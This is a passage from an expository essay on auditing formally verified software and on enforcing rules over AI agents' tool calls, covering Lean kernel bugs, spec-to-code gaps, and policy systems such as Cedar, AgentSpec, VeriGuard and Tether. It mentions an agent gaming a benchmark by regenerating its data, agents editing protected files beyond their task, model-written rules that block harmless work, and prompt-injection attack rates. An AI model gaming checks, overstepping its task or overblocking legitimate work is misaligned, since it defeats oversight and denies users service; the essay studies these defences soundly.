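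Somebody also has to compare the theorem with what people write about it. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* audits 26 Lean files behind the site's own pages, using the four questions that Xena recommends: whether the file states what the page claims, whether it compiles, whether it uses only the axioms the page names, and whether a second kernel accepts it. Six kernels accepted all 26 files, yet thirteen statements on the pages claimed more than the files proved. Under the newest version of Lean, two files no longer compiled, and eight theorems depended on an axiom that their pages didn't mention, because Lean's own library had changed. The axiom was one of the standard three and did no harm, but auditors should record which version of Lean they used.

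### The proof checker

On July 25, 2026, Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, made with AI assistance. The conjecture says that repeatedly halving a number if it is even, and tripling it and adding 1 if it is odd, always leads to 1. The disproof was wrong, even though it contained no `sorry` and was accepted by both Lean's kernel and nanoda, an independent kernel in Rust.

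De Moura (2026) explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that the two kernels had unrelated bugs. Lean's kernel failed to check one part of certain recursive data types. Nanoda checked that part, but an old version accepted a different kind of faulty expression. The disproof put such an expression in the part that Lean's kernel skipped. Nanoda's developer had fixed the bug about a week earlier, so an up-to-date copy would have rejected the disproof. A third checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as Lean's kernel because its developer had ported that part of the code.

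Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, draws a harsher lesson from the episode. Paulson knows of no case in which an independent checker has caught an error that got past a proof assistant's kernel, and compares storing proofs for rechecking to towing a spare car that also turns out not to work. The record looks poor, but it mostly dates from a time when few people were trying to fool a kernel. A second kernel is more useful against an agent that searches for weaknesses, because the agent must then find a flaw in each kernel and exploit both with the same proof. The Collatz case shows that such a search can succeed, so multiplying the two kernels' small failure probabilities would not give a reliable estimate of the risk.

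Lean's developers have since added more checkers. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) introduces con-leche, a kernel written in Lean, with a proof that it can't accept a contradiction. Claude wrote the kernel and the proof under close supervision. The proof assumes that ordinary set theory is consistent. Lean's official kernel checked the proof, so the guarantee depends on that kernel. A bug in the compiler that builds con-leche could still cause a false result, so the developers had AI translate con-leche into Rust and proved that the translation follows the same checking algorithm. Rust's compiler is unlikely to have the same bug. One command now runs a project through all these kernels, and con-leche checks all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds.

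An auditor should run that command on a clean machine and not rely on what an editor displays. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Ilunga, 2026) shows a screenshot of a nonsensical proof with Lean's blue check marks beside it. A bug in a low-level function for cutting up strings caused this, and the kernel's logic was sound.

### Whether the model matches the code

Boris Cherny got 16 sets of bug fixes for Anthropic's agent toolkit from a formal version that Claude wrote in Lean and sometimes in TLA+, a language for describing how a system moves from one state to the next. Suppose the formal version loses a message when two events happen in an unusual order. A developer can try that order in the real program. If the message disappears there too, the bug is real, even if the formal version is wrong in other ways.

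A claim that no such bugs remain, by contrast, depends on the whole formal version being accurate. Tolmach and Klaus point out that when a model reads code and rewrites it in Lean, the result is the model's interpretation, which may leave out an error path. Every theorem about the Lean version could then be true while the program fails on that path. They also describe a benchmark in which researchers asked Claude to formalize the etcd database's implementation of Raft, a protocol by which several servers agree on one sequence of commands. Claude returned essentially the specification in the appendix to the original Raft paper, which passed every check but had little to do with etcd. Specifications from leading models scored nearly 100% on syntax and about 46% on agreement with the actual code.

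An auditor should therefore ask how the formal version was produced. Ideally, it was translated mechanically. Runtime Verification's *Verifying Linux's Rust Code* describes a pipeline that extracts Rust code into Lean automatically. Where the tools can't handle a feature, people rewrite that fragment and add compile-time assertions that tie it to the original. Translators have bugs too. Kaashoek and Zeldovich found one in a tool that converts a description of RISC-V processors into Lean. In the original, "A and B" never runs B when A is false, but the Lean version ran B anyway, including any side effects. Fixing the tool fixed every instance of the error, an advantage over fixing a single model-written translation. The Ethereum Foundation sensibly lists such extraction steps among the things one verification project takes on trust.

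If no translator exists, the auditor can compare how the formal version and the real program behave. For a program that turns inputs into outputs, the auditor runs both on the same random inputs and compares the results. For a system of many servers, the order of events matters as much as the inputs, so engineers use trace validation, in which they record the events in real runs and check that the formal version allows each sequence.

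Antithesis' *Verifying formal models of Raft implementations* (2026) applies trace validation to two widely used Raft libraries. Researchers proved the Raft protocol correct years ago, but Antithesis keeps finding bugs in every major implementation it tests, because developers change the protocol for speed or add features that the proof never covered. Its engineers had Claude infer a TLA+ model of each library, then alternated between testing the library, checking the model and attempting proofs. They stopped when the proofs succeeded and every recorded run fit the model. This gives much stronger evidence about the code than proofs about a model that nobody compared with the code. The code could still depart from the model in a rare sequence of events that no test run produced, and Antithesis describes the result as a proof about the libraries' designs.

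### Where verified software has failed

The clearest evidence that proof works where people apply it comes from a 2011 study in which Xuejun Yang and colleagues tested C compilers on random programs. They found bugs in CompCert only in its unverified part.

Pedro Fonseca and colleagues found a similar pattern in 2017, when they reviewed and tested three distributed systems whose code had machine-checked proofs. They reported 16 bugs, some of which could crash servers or produce wrong results. None was in the verified protocols. Most were in the code that connected the verified part to the network, the disk and the rest of the computer, where the proofs relied on assumptions that didn't hold. Others were in the specifications and the verification tools.

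Lean-zip is a Lean version of zlib with a theorem that compressing and then decompressing data under a gibibyte returns the original. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (kirancodes.me) describes a test of the code with a Claude agent. The author removed the theorems and documentation so that the agent wouldn't give up if it learned the code was verified, then told it to attack what was left. Sixteen fuzzers ran for about 19 hours and executed the program 105 million times. They found no memory errors in the library's own code, but found two faults outside the proof.

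One bug was in the code that opens ZIP archives, and nobody had proved anything about that code. An archive records the size of each compressed file, and lean-zip used that number without comparing it with the size of the archive. A 156-byte archive with a recorded size of several exabytes made the program run out of memory and crash. The standard `unzip` program handles such a file without trouble.

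The other flaw was in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that every compiled Lean program relies on. To store n bytes, the runtime reserved 24 + n bytes. When n was 2⁶⁴ − 1, the largest value a 64-bit number can hold, that sum wrapped around to 23. The program then reserved only 23 bytes and could read far more data into them. Every version of Lean up to that point had the flaw, so it affected far more than one compression library.

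The round-trip theorem does little to explain the absence of memory errors, because it covers only data that lean-zip itself compressed, and an attacker can send anything. The protection came mainly from the Lean language, whose type system prevents many such errors whether or not anyone proves a theorem. The theorem has been useful for letting agents keep rewriting the library for speed. According to Lorica, lean-zip compressed a 212 MB test collection in 4.57 seconds in one benchmark, compared with 5.77 seconds for a Rust implementation. Other libraries were faster still and lean-zip used more memory, but the theorem does not cover speed or memory use.

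### Proving the compiled program

A proof about source code assumes that the compiler translates the code correctly. An auditor can look for a verified compiler such as CompCert, or compile the program with two different compilers and compare the results. Another option is to prove the theorem about the machine code, as Anthropic did for RISC-V versions of open-source libraries.

Most desktop computers and servers use x86 processors instead, whose instruction set is much harder to describe. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents a Lean proof about a complete x86 program running under Linux, from loading to exit. The program includes glibc, the standard C library on most Linux systems, which accounts for much of the difficulty. Before a program's own code starts, glibc runs about ten times as many distinct instructions as the simpler library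 in the RISC-V work. Its individual functions can also be more complex. For the function that compares two pieces of text, the version glibc selected for the test machine has 316 instructions with 45 jumps, compared with 14 instructions and 4 jumps in the simpler library.

| | Proof about source code | Proof about machine code |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning of the programming language | Trusted | Not needed |
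| Compiler and linker | Trusted, unless they have their own proofs | Not needed |
| Startup code and system libraries | Usually trusted | Part of the proof, if the file contains them |
| Instruction set | Left to the compiler | Trusted, and somebody must describe it in detail |
| Operating system's treatment of the program | Usually a short list of assumptions | Trusted, and somebody must describe it in detail |
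| What the theorem covers | Every correct compilation | One particular file |

Leip argues that the exchange shrinks the trusted base overall, since machine instructions have a simpler meaning than a high-level language, and one description of them serves every language that compiles to them. This seems right for C, whose rules are notoriously intricate. But the theorem is narrower than "this program is safe on x86". It assumes the same processor model as the developers' test machine, which matters because glibc selects different code for different processors. It also assumes that Linux never refuses certain requests for memory and that nothing outside the program interferes with it. The theorem allows a crash during glibc's startup, since its guarantee about how the program ends applies only to runs that reach the program's own code. It does, however, limit what a failed startup can do,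 such as what it may print.

Any change to the source code produces a new file, which needs a new proof. This would once have made the approach hopeless, but Kaashoek and Zeldovich report that an agent repaired all the proofs within several hours after each recompilation of the operating system they verified.

Descriptions of hardware and operating systems also need checking. An auditor should prefer an official description that many people use, and ask whether anyone has run the same small programs on both the description and real processors. Even the official RISC-V model had an error. Processors keep a table of the memory pages a program may use, and mark a page's entry when the program uses that page. In the model, one processor core marking an entry could restore it just after another core had deleted it. Kaashoek and Zeldovich found the error when they couldn't finish a proof about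 the table, and the model's developers agreed it was an error.

An official description can also be more reliable than a test machine. Under the RISC-V specification, the operating system must make those notes itself unless it configures the hardware to make them. Developers had always tested the same operating system on an emulator that makes the notes by default, so the system neither made them nor configured the hardware to do so. It passed every test but would have failed on hardware that followed the specification.

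### Saying what was proved

Keles (2026) argues in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* that people should say which properties of which program have been verified, rather than speak of "formally verified software". A bug report is easy to check because it describes one failure that anyone can reproduce. A proof is harder to check because its claim covers every input, and a mistake in any trusted definition can undermine that claim. When verification took years, readers could assume that experts with reputations to protect had chosen meaningful theorems. Keles guesses that AI has multiplied the amount of "formally verified software" by perhaps a thousand, and readers can't rely on reputation to judge all of it.

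Applying this advice to earlier claims is one way to test it. "Lean-zip is verified" suggests that opening an archive with it is safe. "Lean-zip returns the original data after compression and decompression, for data under a gibibyte" doesn't mention archives, so a careful reader would know to ask about them. But the advice would not have exposed the overflow in Lean's runtime. Keles also wants every claim to come with a list of what is trusted, and the runtime would have been on that list, but few readers would have guessed from its name that it had a bug.

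Anthropic's one-line summary of the project on open-source libraries is that Claude proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 libraries. This names a kind of property, but the libraries contain a lot of code that the proofs don't cover. The EconoTimes headline is clumsier but more accurate, because it refers to no-crash proofs for 239 fuzz-test entry points.

A precisely worded claim can still be wrong, as the thirteen overstatements on Artificial Wasteland's pages show, and the name of a property can hide a bad definition. "Forward secrecy of Signal's messages" satisfies Keles's rule, but a reader has to trust that the Lean definition of forward secrecy is right. Following the rule makes a claim possible to audit, but someone still has to do the audit. The title of Keles's essay goes too far, though, because a specialist can review a few thousand lines of definitions, if slowly,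 and some theorems are about behavior that anyone can recognize.

### Learning from what happens in use

An audit before release can compare a specification only with what people already know they want, and an environment model only with what they know about the world. Krentsel and colleagues therefore put an outer loop around the inner loop of writing and checking code. The outer loop can change what the inner loop holds fixed (the requirements, the environment model and the evaluator) when evidence shows that one of them was wrong. It has five steps:

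1. Keep the evidence needed to reproduce the behavior.
2. Decide whether the fault lies in the program, the requirements, the environment model, the evaluator or a safeguard around the program.
3. Revise whatever was at fault.
4. Run the inner loop again.
5. Release the new version gradually, with limits on who is exposed, stated conditions for stopping, and a tested way to recover.

For the key-value store that regenerated its benchmark data, Krentsel and colleagues would add a requirement to preserve any value a client supplies and switch the benchmark to unpredictable values. They might also add a monitor that compares what the store returns with what clients wrote. If they fixed only the program, another agent could use the same trick.

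They want agents to write monitors for the assumptions of a proof as well as for its requirements. With the early lean-zip theorem, for example, a monitor could report any file over a gibibyte. The library might still handle that file correctly, but the operator would know that the theorem didn't cover it. Monitors based on the same documents as the program can have the same omissions, so operators also need measurements from other sources.

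A gradual release might begin by replaying old traffic through the new version, then run it beside the old one without letting its answers reach anyone, then use it to serve a small group of users. This limits the damage from a fault but may not reveal it. If a fault affects one request in a million, a trial of 10,000 requests has about a 1% chance of triggering it, and even a trial of a million has only a 63% chance.

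The loop depends on somebody noticing that something went wrong. Users of the key-value store would complain as soon as it returned wrong data, but users of a messaging app with predictable keys would not notice somebody reading their messages. When faults are silent or irreversible, more of the work has to happen before release. Krentsel and colleagues accept this, and recommend that the effort grow with the risk and that accountable people keep authority over the serious decisions.

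### An audit of one published proof

Kaashoek and Zeldovich's xv6 proof is a good subject for an audit because they published the proof files and described the limits in detail. Xv6 is a small Unix-like operating system for teaching, with 6,657 lines of code. The proof takes about 1.6 million lines of Rocq, and the work exposed ten bugs in the kernel and one in a program that runs on it. The main theorem restricts what can appear on the screen. If the user types `echo hello world`, the system may print only `hello world` or one of a few error messages.

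| Question | How to check | Answer for xv6 |
|---|---|---|
| What does the theorem cover? | Read the statement and compare it with the announcement | Console output for certain forms of a few commands, on eight processor cores, including after power cuts |
| Could a useless system satisfy it? | Try to imagine one, then run the real system | Yes, one that prints nothing; running xv6 in an emulator shows that it does print |
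| How much must a person read? | List every definition that the statement uses | 4,627 lines, plus 21,212 lines of the official RISC-V model |
| Are there added axioms or unfinished steps? | List them for the final theorem | An agent added an axiom during the work, so run this check on the published files |
| Can we trust the proof checker? | Recheck with another one | Rocq checked the proof, and the researchers later ported all of it to Lean |
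| Does the formal version match the code? | Find out who or what translated it | The proof is about the exact bytes of the compiled kernel |
| Can we trust the compiler? | See whether the theorem is about source or machine code | No need |
| Does the hardware match its description? | Run the same tests on both | The team compared its model with results from an emulator and two processor designs |
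| What is missing? | Read the limitations and look for more | Whether programs ever finish, whether one process can read another's data, and most other commands |

The theorem assumes that writes by one core become visible to the others in the order in which the core made them. It doesn't cover processors that reorder writes, which the RISC-V standard also permits.

The researchers themselves nearly settled for a theorem that a useless system could satisfy. Toward the end, they asked an agent to confirm that every part of the project was finished, and it answered that crash safety was not. Rocq had accepted a theorem that files survive a power cut, but the theorem assumed that after every restart the disk held a fresh copy of the original files instead of whatever was on it when the power failed. A design document had mentioned this assumption in one of many bullet points, and nobody had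 read that far. The final theorem covers a session in which the user saves the word "again" to a file, the power goes off and on, and a search of the file has to print "again". With a fresh disk, the file would not exist. The researchers would have found the mistake if they had written out that session at the start and asked whether the theorem required the search to print "again".

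## Writing and enforcing rules for what an AI agent may do

Many agents have much less freedom than a coding agent with a command line. A customer-service agent may be able to act only through a few tools that its developers supply, such as tools for looking up orders, sending emails and paying refunds. Each tool call consists of an operation and its details, for example `refund(customer: 4127, amount: 600)`. Ordinary software can check the call against a rule before any money moves, and nobody has to specify what the model should think or say. This is the most direct way to apply formal specification to AI behavior.

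### From a proposed action to a decision

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division, sells a service that does this. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* starts from the observation that a language model can't move money itself. It can only produce text that asks for a tool, and a separate program runs the tool. Amazon therefore puts a gateway between the agent and its tools, and treats the model as untrusted. A refund goes through these steps:

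1. The model proposes an action, with its details.
2. The gateway gathers the facts that the rules need. The amount comes from the model's proposal. Other facts, such as the customer's membership tier, come from an identity token that the model can't alter.
3. A policy engine applies the rules, which are in a language called Cedar. Each rule either permits or forbids some actions. An action may go ahead only if at least one rule permits it and none forbids it.
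4. The gateway runs the tool or refuses.
5. If any rules depend on earlier actions, the engine records the request and its outcome.

A new model, or a misleading instruction in a customer's email, can change what the agent proposes in step 1 but not the rules in step 3. However, the rules work only if the facts from step 2 are accurate. Suppose a rule requires a manager's approval, and the model fills in whether an action is "approved". The action could then pass the rule even if no manager had approved it. That value should come from the system where managers give approval.

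### The refund rule

Suppose a company's written policy is "no refund above $1,000 without approval". In simplified notation, the obvious rule is:

```
permit refund(customer, amount)
    when amount ≤ 1000
      or a manager has approved this refund
```

The agent refunds a customer $600, and an hour later refunds the same customer another $600. Each refund satisfies the rule, so the policy engine correctly allows both, and the customer receives $1,200 without any manager being told. If the company wanted a manager to review any customer whose refunds total more than $1,000, the English sentence already contained a requirement gap.

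Cedar alone can't fix this, because it considers one request at a time and always gives the same answer to the same request. In August 2026, AWS released Dogwood, an extension of Cedar whose rules can refer to what the agent did earlier, as InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) describes. With a rule of that kind, the company can keep a running total:

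```
total = sum of the amounts in all refund requests
        for this customer in the past 24 hours,
        including the current request

forbid refund(customer, amount)
    when total > 1000
     and no manager has approved this refund
```

The first $600 refund goes through. The second would bring the total to $1,200, so the gateway refuses it until a manager approves. A $600 refund to somebody else is unaffected. AWS's *Authoring temporal policies* gives the real syntax for a similar rule, which blocks transfers once their sum over five minutes reaches 3,000.

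The total has to count requests rather than completed refunds. InfoQ recounts an example in which an agent requests three $2,000 transfers at once under a $5,000 cap. A rule that totals completed transfers would allow all three because none has completed yet, while a rule that totals requests would stop the third. Agents often make several calls at once, so this would come up in ordinary use. The drawback of counting requests is that failed attempts count too. If the bank rejects a $600 refund and the agent tries again, the requests total $1,200 and the second attempt needs a manager's approval.

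The word "this" in "approved this refund" also needs a precise meaning. Otherwise, a manager who approved one refund would have approved them all. In an example about selling shares in AWS's *Temporal policies*, the approval must be less than an hour old and match both the stock and the number of shares. A refund approval should match the customer and the amount, and the company will probably want each approval to work only once.

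The repaired rule still requires judgment. Amazon's history rules cover at most the past 24 hours of a single session, so a $600 refund on Monday and another on Wednesday would both go through. AWS warns against treating such a total as a hard limit. A company that wants a monthly limit has to calculate the total from its own refund records and supply it as a fact. It also has to decide whether store credit counts and whether a married couple with two accounts is one customer or two.

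These rules can limit a refund to the price of the order, but they can't be used to check whether the refund is deserved, for example whether the coat really arrived with a torn sleeve. *Sapien* (2026), another language for rules about sequences of tool calls, lets an author write such a condition in plain English and has a language model decide whether it holds. This makes the rule more useful, but the guarantee then depends on a model again, at least for that condition.

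### What Cedar can prove about a set of rules

Cedar has no loops and no memory, which limits what it can express but makes it easy to reason about. Cedar Analysis translates the rules into logical formulas and proves properties of them that hold for every possible request. AWS gives several examples of what it can prove. A rule that requires a customer's tier to be both Gold and Platinum can never permit anything, and its author presumably meant "or". A rule that permits discounts on orders of at least 100 items, or of fewer than 100, permits discounts on every order. If one rule permits Gold customers' refunds below $100 and another forbids their refunds below $500, the first has no effect.

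The tool can also compare two versions of the rules. In one example, a company gives bulk discounts except on limited editions. Somebody then narrows the exception to limited-edition orders of more than 200 items. The analysis shows that the new rules permit more than the old ones, even though the added condition looks stricter. For instance, an order for 73 limited-edition items now gets the discount.

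These proofs can find rules that are almost certainly mistakes, whatever the company wanted, but not a sensible-looking rule that differs from the company's policy. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* contains such a rule, apparently by accident. The requirement says refunds must be "$500 or less", but the Cedar rule below it requires `amount < 500`, so the gateway would refuse a refund of exactly $500. The rule is neither contradictory nor redundant, so these proofs wouldn't flag it, but a single test with $500 would expose the error.

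Rules about past events can't be analyzed this way at all, which InfoQ reports is why AWS made Dogwood a separate language. The running-total rule is closer to what the company wants than the single-refund rule, but Amazon's tools can prove less about it. It also depends on a complete and trustworthy record of events. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) applied formal rules to recorded runs from existing benchmarks and found that the rules' value depends as much on what the record contains as on what the rule language can express. For example, if the record leaves out customer numbers, no rule in any language can total the refunds for each customer.

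### What researchers have proved and what they have tested

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) presents an early general-purpose language for writing rules for agents. Each rule has a trigger, a check and a response. For example, before any bank transfer, the system checks whether the recipient is a verified family member and, if not, asks the user to confirm. Other possible responses are to stop, run a substitute action, or have the model reconsider.

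With handwritten rules, AgentSpec stopped over 90% of the unsafe programs that a coding agent tried to run. The rules also stopped a robot in a simulated household from carrying out any dangerous instructions, when it had previously carried out up to 79% of them in some categories. The robot's success rate on safe tasks fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. Checking the rules' conditions took about 3 milliseconds in coding runs that lasted 25 seconds on average.

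Nobody proved anything about these rules. One of them stops the robot from pouring liquid onto anything not on a list of objects that may get wet, such as houseplants. This rule alone prevented 96 dangerous scenarios, but it is correct only if the list is correct. The researchers also wrote their rules from the benchmark's descriptions of the risks, so the results show that the language can express those hazards but are weaker evidence about hazards that nobody has described.

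*VeriGuard* (Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues, 2025) adds a proof. A model turns a request in English into a Python function that allows or refuses an action, and writes preconditions and postconditions for it. The system asks the user about ambiguities, tests the function, and then uses the program verifier Nagini to prove that the function meets those conditions. For the refund rule, a postcondition might be that whenever the function returns "allow", the total is at most $1,000 or a manager has approved.

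That theorem takes the function's inputs as given. While the agent runs, a language model fills them in from the agent's text. If the model reads $6,000 as $600, the verified function makes a correct decision about the wrong number. A model also wrote the postconditions, and Miculicich and colleagues acknowledge that the user has to check them by hand.

In tests with Gemini 2.5 Flash, attackers who had planted instructions for the agent succeeded 51.9% of the time without a defense and never with VeriGuard. A simpler guard, which asked a language model whether each action broke the policy, also reduced the rate to zero, but the agent completed only 40% of its tasks with it, compared with 63% with VeriGuard. When the researchers added VeriGuard's parts one at a time, the attack success rate had fallen to zero before they added the proof. The experiment is good evidence for the design as a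 whole, but it doesn't show that the proof made a difference, though a proof should matter most for inputs that no benchmark contains.

The strongest recent work applies proof to rules about an agent's past actions, and to agents that use a command line. A command such as `python report.py` can't be judged by its text alone, because it might read or send any number of files. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026), a system mostly from Google DeepMind, runs each command in a disposable layer over the file system and holds its network requests. It monitors the command's calls to the operating system and translates them into eleven kinds of action, such as read, copy and upload. If the rules permit every action, the changes take effect; otherwise, the system discards them.

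Tether keeps a label on every file. Suppose the agent may upload a public status report but not the company's inventory. If it copies the inventory over the report, the report takes on the label "sensitive", and the upload command that worked before now fails. A single rule against uploading files with that label applies however many intermediate copies the agent makes.

The rules are written in Lean. Sistla and colleagues proved that seven properties of a 24-rule policy hold for action sequences of any length. One is that if the agent starts without secret data, nothing labeled secret ever reaches the model. The proofs work much like loop-invariant proofs, with each permitted action taking the place of one pass through the loop.

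The theorems cover the eleven abstract actions. The part of Tether that works out which actions a command performed has no proof. The researchers tested that part on generated file operations for which they knew the right answer. If it missed a copy, the theorems would still be true, but the copied file would have the wrong label.

| System | What is proved | What is only tested or trusted |
|---|---|---|
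| AgentSpec | Nothing | The rules, and the functions that check their conditions |
| VeriGuard | The decision function meets its postconditions | Whether the postconditions match the request, and the facts that a model extracts |
| Cedar | Whether rules conflict, permit everything or nothing, or have become looser | Whether the rules match the policy, and whether the facts are true |
| Tether | Seven properties of one set of rules, for any sequence of actions | The translation from commands to actions, and the labels that people assign |

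Users must also trust the checking software itself. According to Sistla and colleagues, Cedar's developers use verification-guided development, with a formal version in Lean and a faster one in Rust. None of the four systems proves anything about the agent's model. The model can still propose any action, so the check has to sit outside it.

### When a model writes the rules

Most companies already have their policies in prose, and a model can translate these into formal rules much as it translates other requirements. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) points out that strict enforcement guarantees little if the rules are wrong, and that existing systems usually rely on a model to translate them, with nobody validating its output.

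The AgentSpec researchers had OpenAI's o1, a model from 2024, write rules for all three of their settings. Its rules caught 87% of the risky code, but some covered only the sensitive files named in the examples it had seen. When told to prevent unsafe pouring, o1 banned all pouring, including watering a houseplant. For self-driving cars, its rules limited speed in fog and rain only in the fast lane.

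Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), in *NOMOS*, measured how often such rules can't work. They had a model extract rules from an airline's and a retailer's customer-service policies, then ran simple automatic checks that needed no prover. The checks repaired or rejected 37% of the airline rules and 13% of the retail ones. One policy clause required the agent to authenticate the user before doing anything else. The model's rule for this clause blocked every tool until the user was authenticated, including the two lookup tools the agent needed for authentication, so no conversation could get started. Other rules referred to details that a tool doesn't have.

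A rule can pass those checks and still be useless. Yu and colleagues therefore replay each rule over recordings of the agent working without rules and count how often it would have blocked a step in a task that ended well. During development, one rule would have blocked 95.9% of the calls to one tool in those tasks.

Replaying good work finds rules that are too strict, but not rules that are too weak, because those block none of it. To find weak rules, a company needs examples of actions it wants refused, just as broken programs expose a weak postcondition. The two $600 refunds would be a good example. In the NOMOS tests, one rule was weaker than the clause it came from and let through a calendar entry it should have stopped.

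Mondl, Maisel and colleagues (2026), in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, use one model to write Cedar rules and a second to critique them. On a medical benchmark, the generated rules covered substantially more of the written policy than earlier handwritten ones. This is an advantage because people who write rules by hand tend to stop early, but a rule can cover a clause and still get it wrong.

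### Prevented violations and blocked work

Enforcing rules can greatly reduce policy violations. In a simulated airline help desk, 66.3% of the changes an agent made without enforced rules broke the written policy, even though the policy was in its instructions. With the NOMOS rules, the rate was 2.6%. In the retail setting, it fell from 30.8% to 6.9%. The airline rate without enforced rules was 36.8% if the policy's clause about asking the customer to confirm is read as allowing one confirmation for a batch of changes.

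The same airline rules also worked for a different model, Llama 3.3 70B, whose rate fell from 86.9% to 7.1%, as one would hope from rules that sit outside the model. However, the 7.1% is based on only 28 changes, compared with 413 before. The agent completed more of its tasks despite making fewer changes, so it wasn't simply giving up.

Blocking an agent's forbidden actions can help it succeed. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) explains that a forbidden change, such as one to a non-changeable booking, may leave the records in a state the agent can't repair. If a check refuses the change, the agent can still try something else. Yu and colleagues report that four handwritten checks from that study raised GPT-4o mini's success rate on airline tasks from 29.6% to 42.0%. They also cite results for FORGE, the system in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026), whose rules can follow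 events across several agents. With FORGE, successes rose from 52 to 88 in 90 trials, though these covered only six selected tasks.

Other rules do prevent useful work. On a set of banking tasks with no attack, the NOMOS rules reduced the agent's success rate from 79.2% to 70.8%. One rule allows payments only to people whom the user has named or paid before. When a user asks the agent to pay a bill in a file, the account number appears only in the bill, so the rule blocks the payment whether the bill is genuine or fraudulent. That may well be the right choice for a bank, but someone should make it deliberately.

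Tether stopped 74 of 1,590 harmless coding runs, or 4.7%. In 50 of them, the agent had edited a protected system file that the task didn't mention, which many companies would want to know about. Another 17 were plainly false alarms. A search through every file on a computer also opens the secret ones, and Tether must treat those as read by the agent. The researchers had refined the policy on runs from the same benchmarks, so the rate could be higher on unfamiliar work.

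A monitor that used Claude Sonnet 5 and had the same policy stopped 3.5% of harmless runs, fewer than Tether did, but it missed about 11% of the harmful ones, while Tether missed none. This comparison includes only runs whose actions Tether could follow. The researchers estimate that 22% to 28% of the runs in the two benchmarks could be judged only by reading what the agent wrote, for instance to see whether a permitted change to a program was a good one. A company also needs a model or a person to judge those runs.

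When harm is rare, even a checker with a low false-alarm rate stops mostly harmless runs. If one run in 1,000 is harmful and a checker stops 4.7% of the harmless ones, it stops about 47 harmless runs for every harmful one. If each stop goes to a manager for approval, the manager may soon start approving without reading. How the system refuses also affects how many tasks the agent completes. In the VeriGuard tests, the agent completed none when the system ended the whole task at the first violation. Blocking only the offending call raised the success rate to 45%, and also telling the agent which rule it had broken raised it to 63%.

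Strict rules therefore make most sense for operations that are hard to undo and can mostly be judged from their details, such as payments, deletions and messages to outsiders. Amazon's service can run a new rule in a mode that records what it would have decided without blocking anything. A company could leave the $1,000 rule in that mode for a few weeks and then review the refunds it would have stopped. If most of them went to customers who had returned two things on the same day, the limit should probably apply to each order instead of each customer.

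## Specifying and checking the behavior of an AI model itself

A gateway can block a $600 refund without examining how the model came to propose it, but it can't check the medical advice a model gives in conversation, because that check depends on what the text means. Proving anything about such advice in advance would require a specification of the model's own behavior.

### A program that nobody designed

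A proof about a sorting function follows the programmer's reasoning, since each loop has a purpose that suggests its invariant. A trained network has no such reasoning behind it. Its behavior comes from a huge number of numerical weights, which training adjusted in small steps to improve a score. Nobody chose the individual weights or documented what each is for.

The postcondition is also missing, because there is no agreed formal definition of a "helpful" or "harmless" answer as there is for a correctly sorted list, which takes two lines to define. Whether an answer about mixing two cleaning products is harmless depends partly on who asked and what they do next, and the text may not reveal either.

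The computation inside a language model has an exact specification. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) points out that a transformer, the network behind most language models, computes the next token (a word or part of one) as a well-defined mathematical function of its weights and the preceding tokens. The paper describes Keystone, a project with collaborators at Imperial College London and EPFL that aims to build verified software for running these models. Such software often processes several customers' queries on one chip, so a fault might expose one customer's data to another. A proof that the software computes the function correctly could cover every prompt. But the proof would also hold for a model trained to give dangerous advice, because the specification takes the weights as given.

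Another approach is to turn the network into a program that people can read. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Max Tegmark describes a network that had learned to add numbers. An automated tool extracted an algorithm from the network and wrote it in Python. The researchers then used Dafny to prove that the algorithm adds any numbers correctly, including ones outside the training set. Tegmark calls this a toy example. The proof covers the extracted program, so to get the guarantee, people must either run that program instead of the network or prove that the two always agree. Addition also has a one-line specification, unlike most tasks people give a language model.

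### What local robustness proves

Researchers can prove a narrower property of some networks, called local robustness. Take a network that labels images, and an image x. The network is robust at x if every input within distance e of x receives the same label as x. Distance often means the largest change to any one pixel, which gives this specification:

```
for every input y:
    if |yᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ e for every pixel i,
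    then label(y) = label(x)
```

A made-up network with only two pixels shows how a proof works. It calculates

```
a = max(0, x₁ + x₂)
b = max(0, x₁ − x₂)
score = a − b
```

and labels the image "stop sign" if the score is above 0. For x = (3, 2), a is 5 and b is 1, so the score is 4 and the label is "stop sign".

If e is 0.5, the first pixel can be anything from 2.5 to 3.5, and the second anything from 1.5 to 2.5. This puts a between 4 and 6, and b between 0 and 2. The score is therefore at least 4 − 2 = 2, so all of the infinitely many images in that range get the right label.

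With e = 1, the same method fails to prove that the network is robust, although it is. Since a is at least 3 and b is at most 3, the method shows only that the score is at least 0. This bound combines the smallest a with the largest b, but no single image produces both. Considering two cases fixes this. If x₁ ≥ x₂, the score is (x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ − x₂) = 2x₂, which is at least 2. If x₁ < x₂, then b is 0 and the score is x₁ + x₂, which is at least 3.

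Each "max" whose result is uncertain can double the number of cases. With 100 of them there could be about 10³⁰ cases, so practical tools use quick bounds where those are good enough and split into cases only where necessary. There are more than a dozen such tools, and an annual competition compares them. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that eight teams competed that year on 16 regular and 9 extended benchmarks. The teams had to fix their tools' settings before the organizers published the final test sets, so nobody could tune a tool to those sets.

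Exact verification is generally practical for networks with thousands to a few million weights, though the limit depends heavily on the network's structure and on e. The largest language models have hundreds of billions of weights or more. Better tools may narrow that gap, but they would still prove robustness, which is only a stand-in for what people want from a network.

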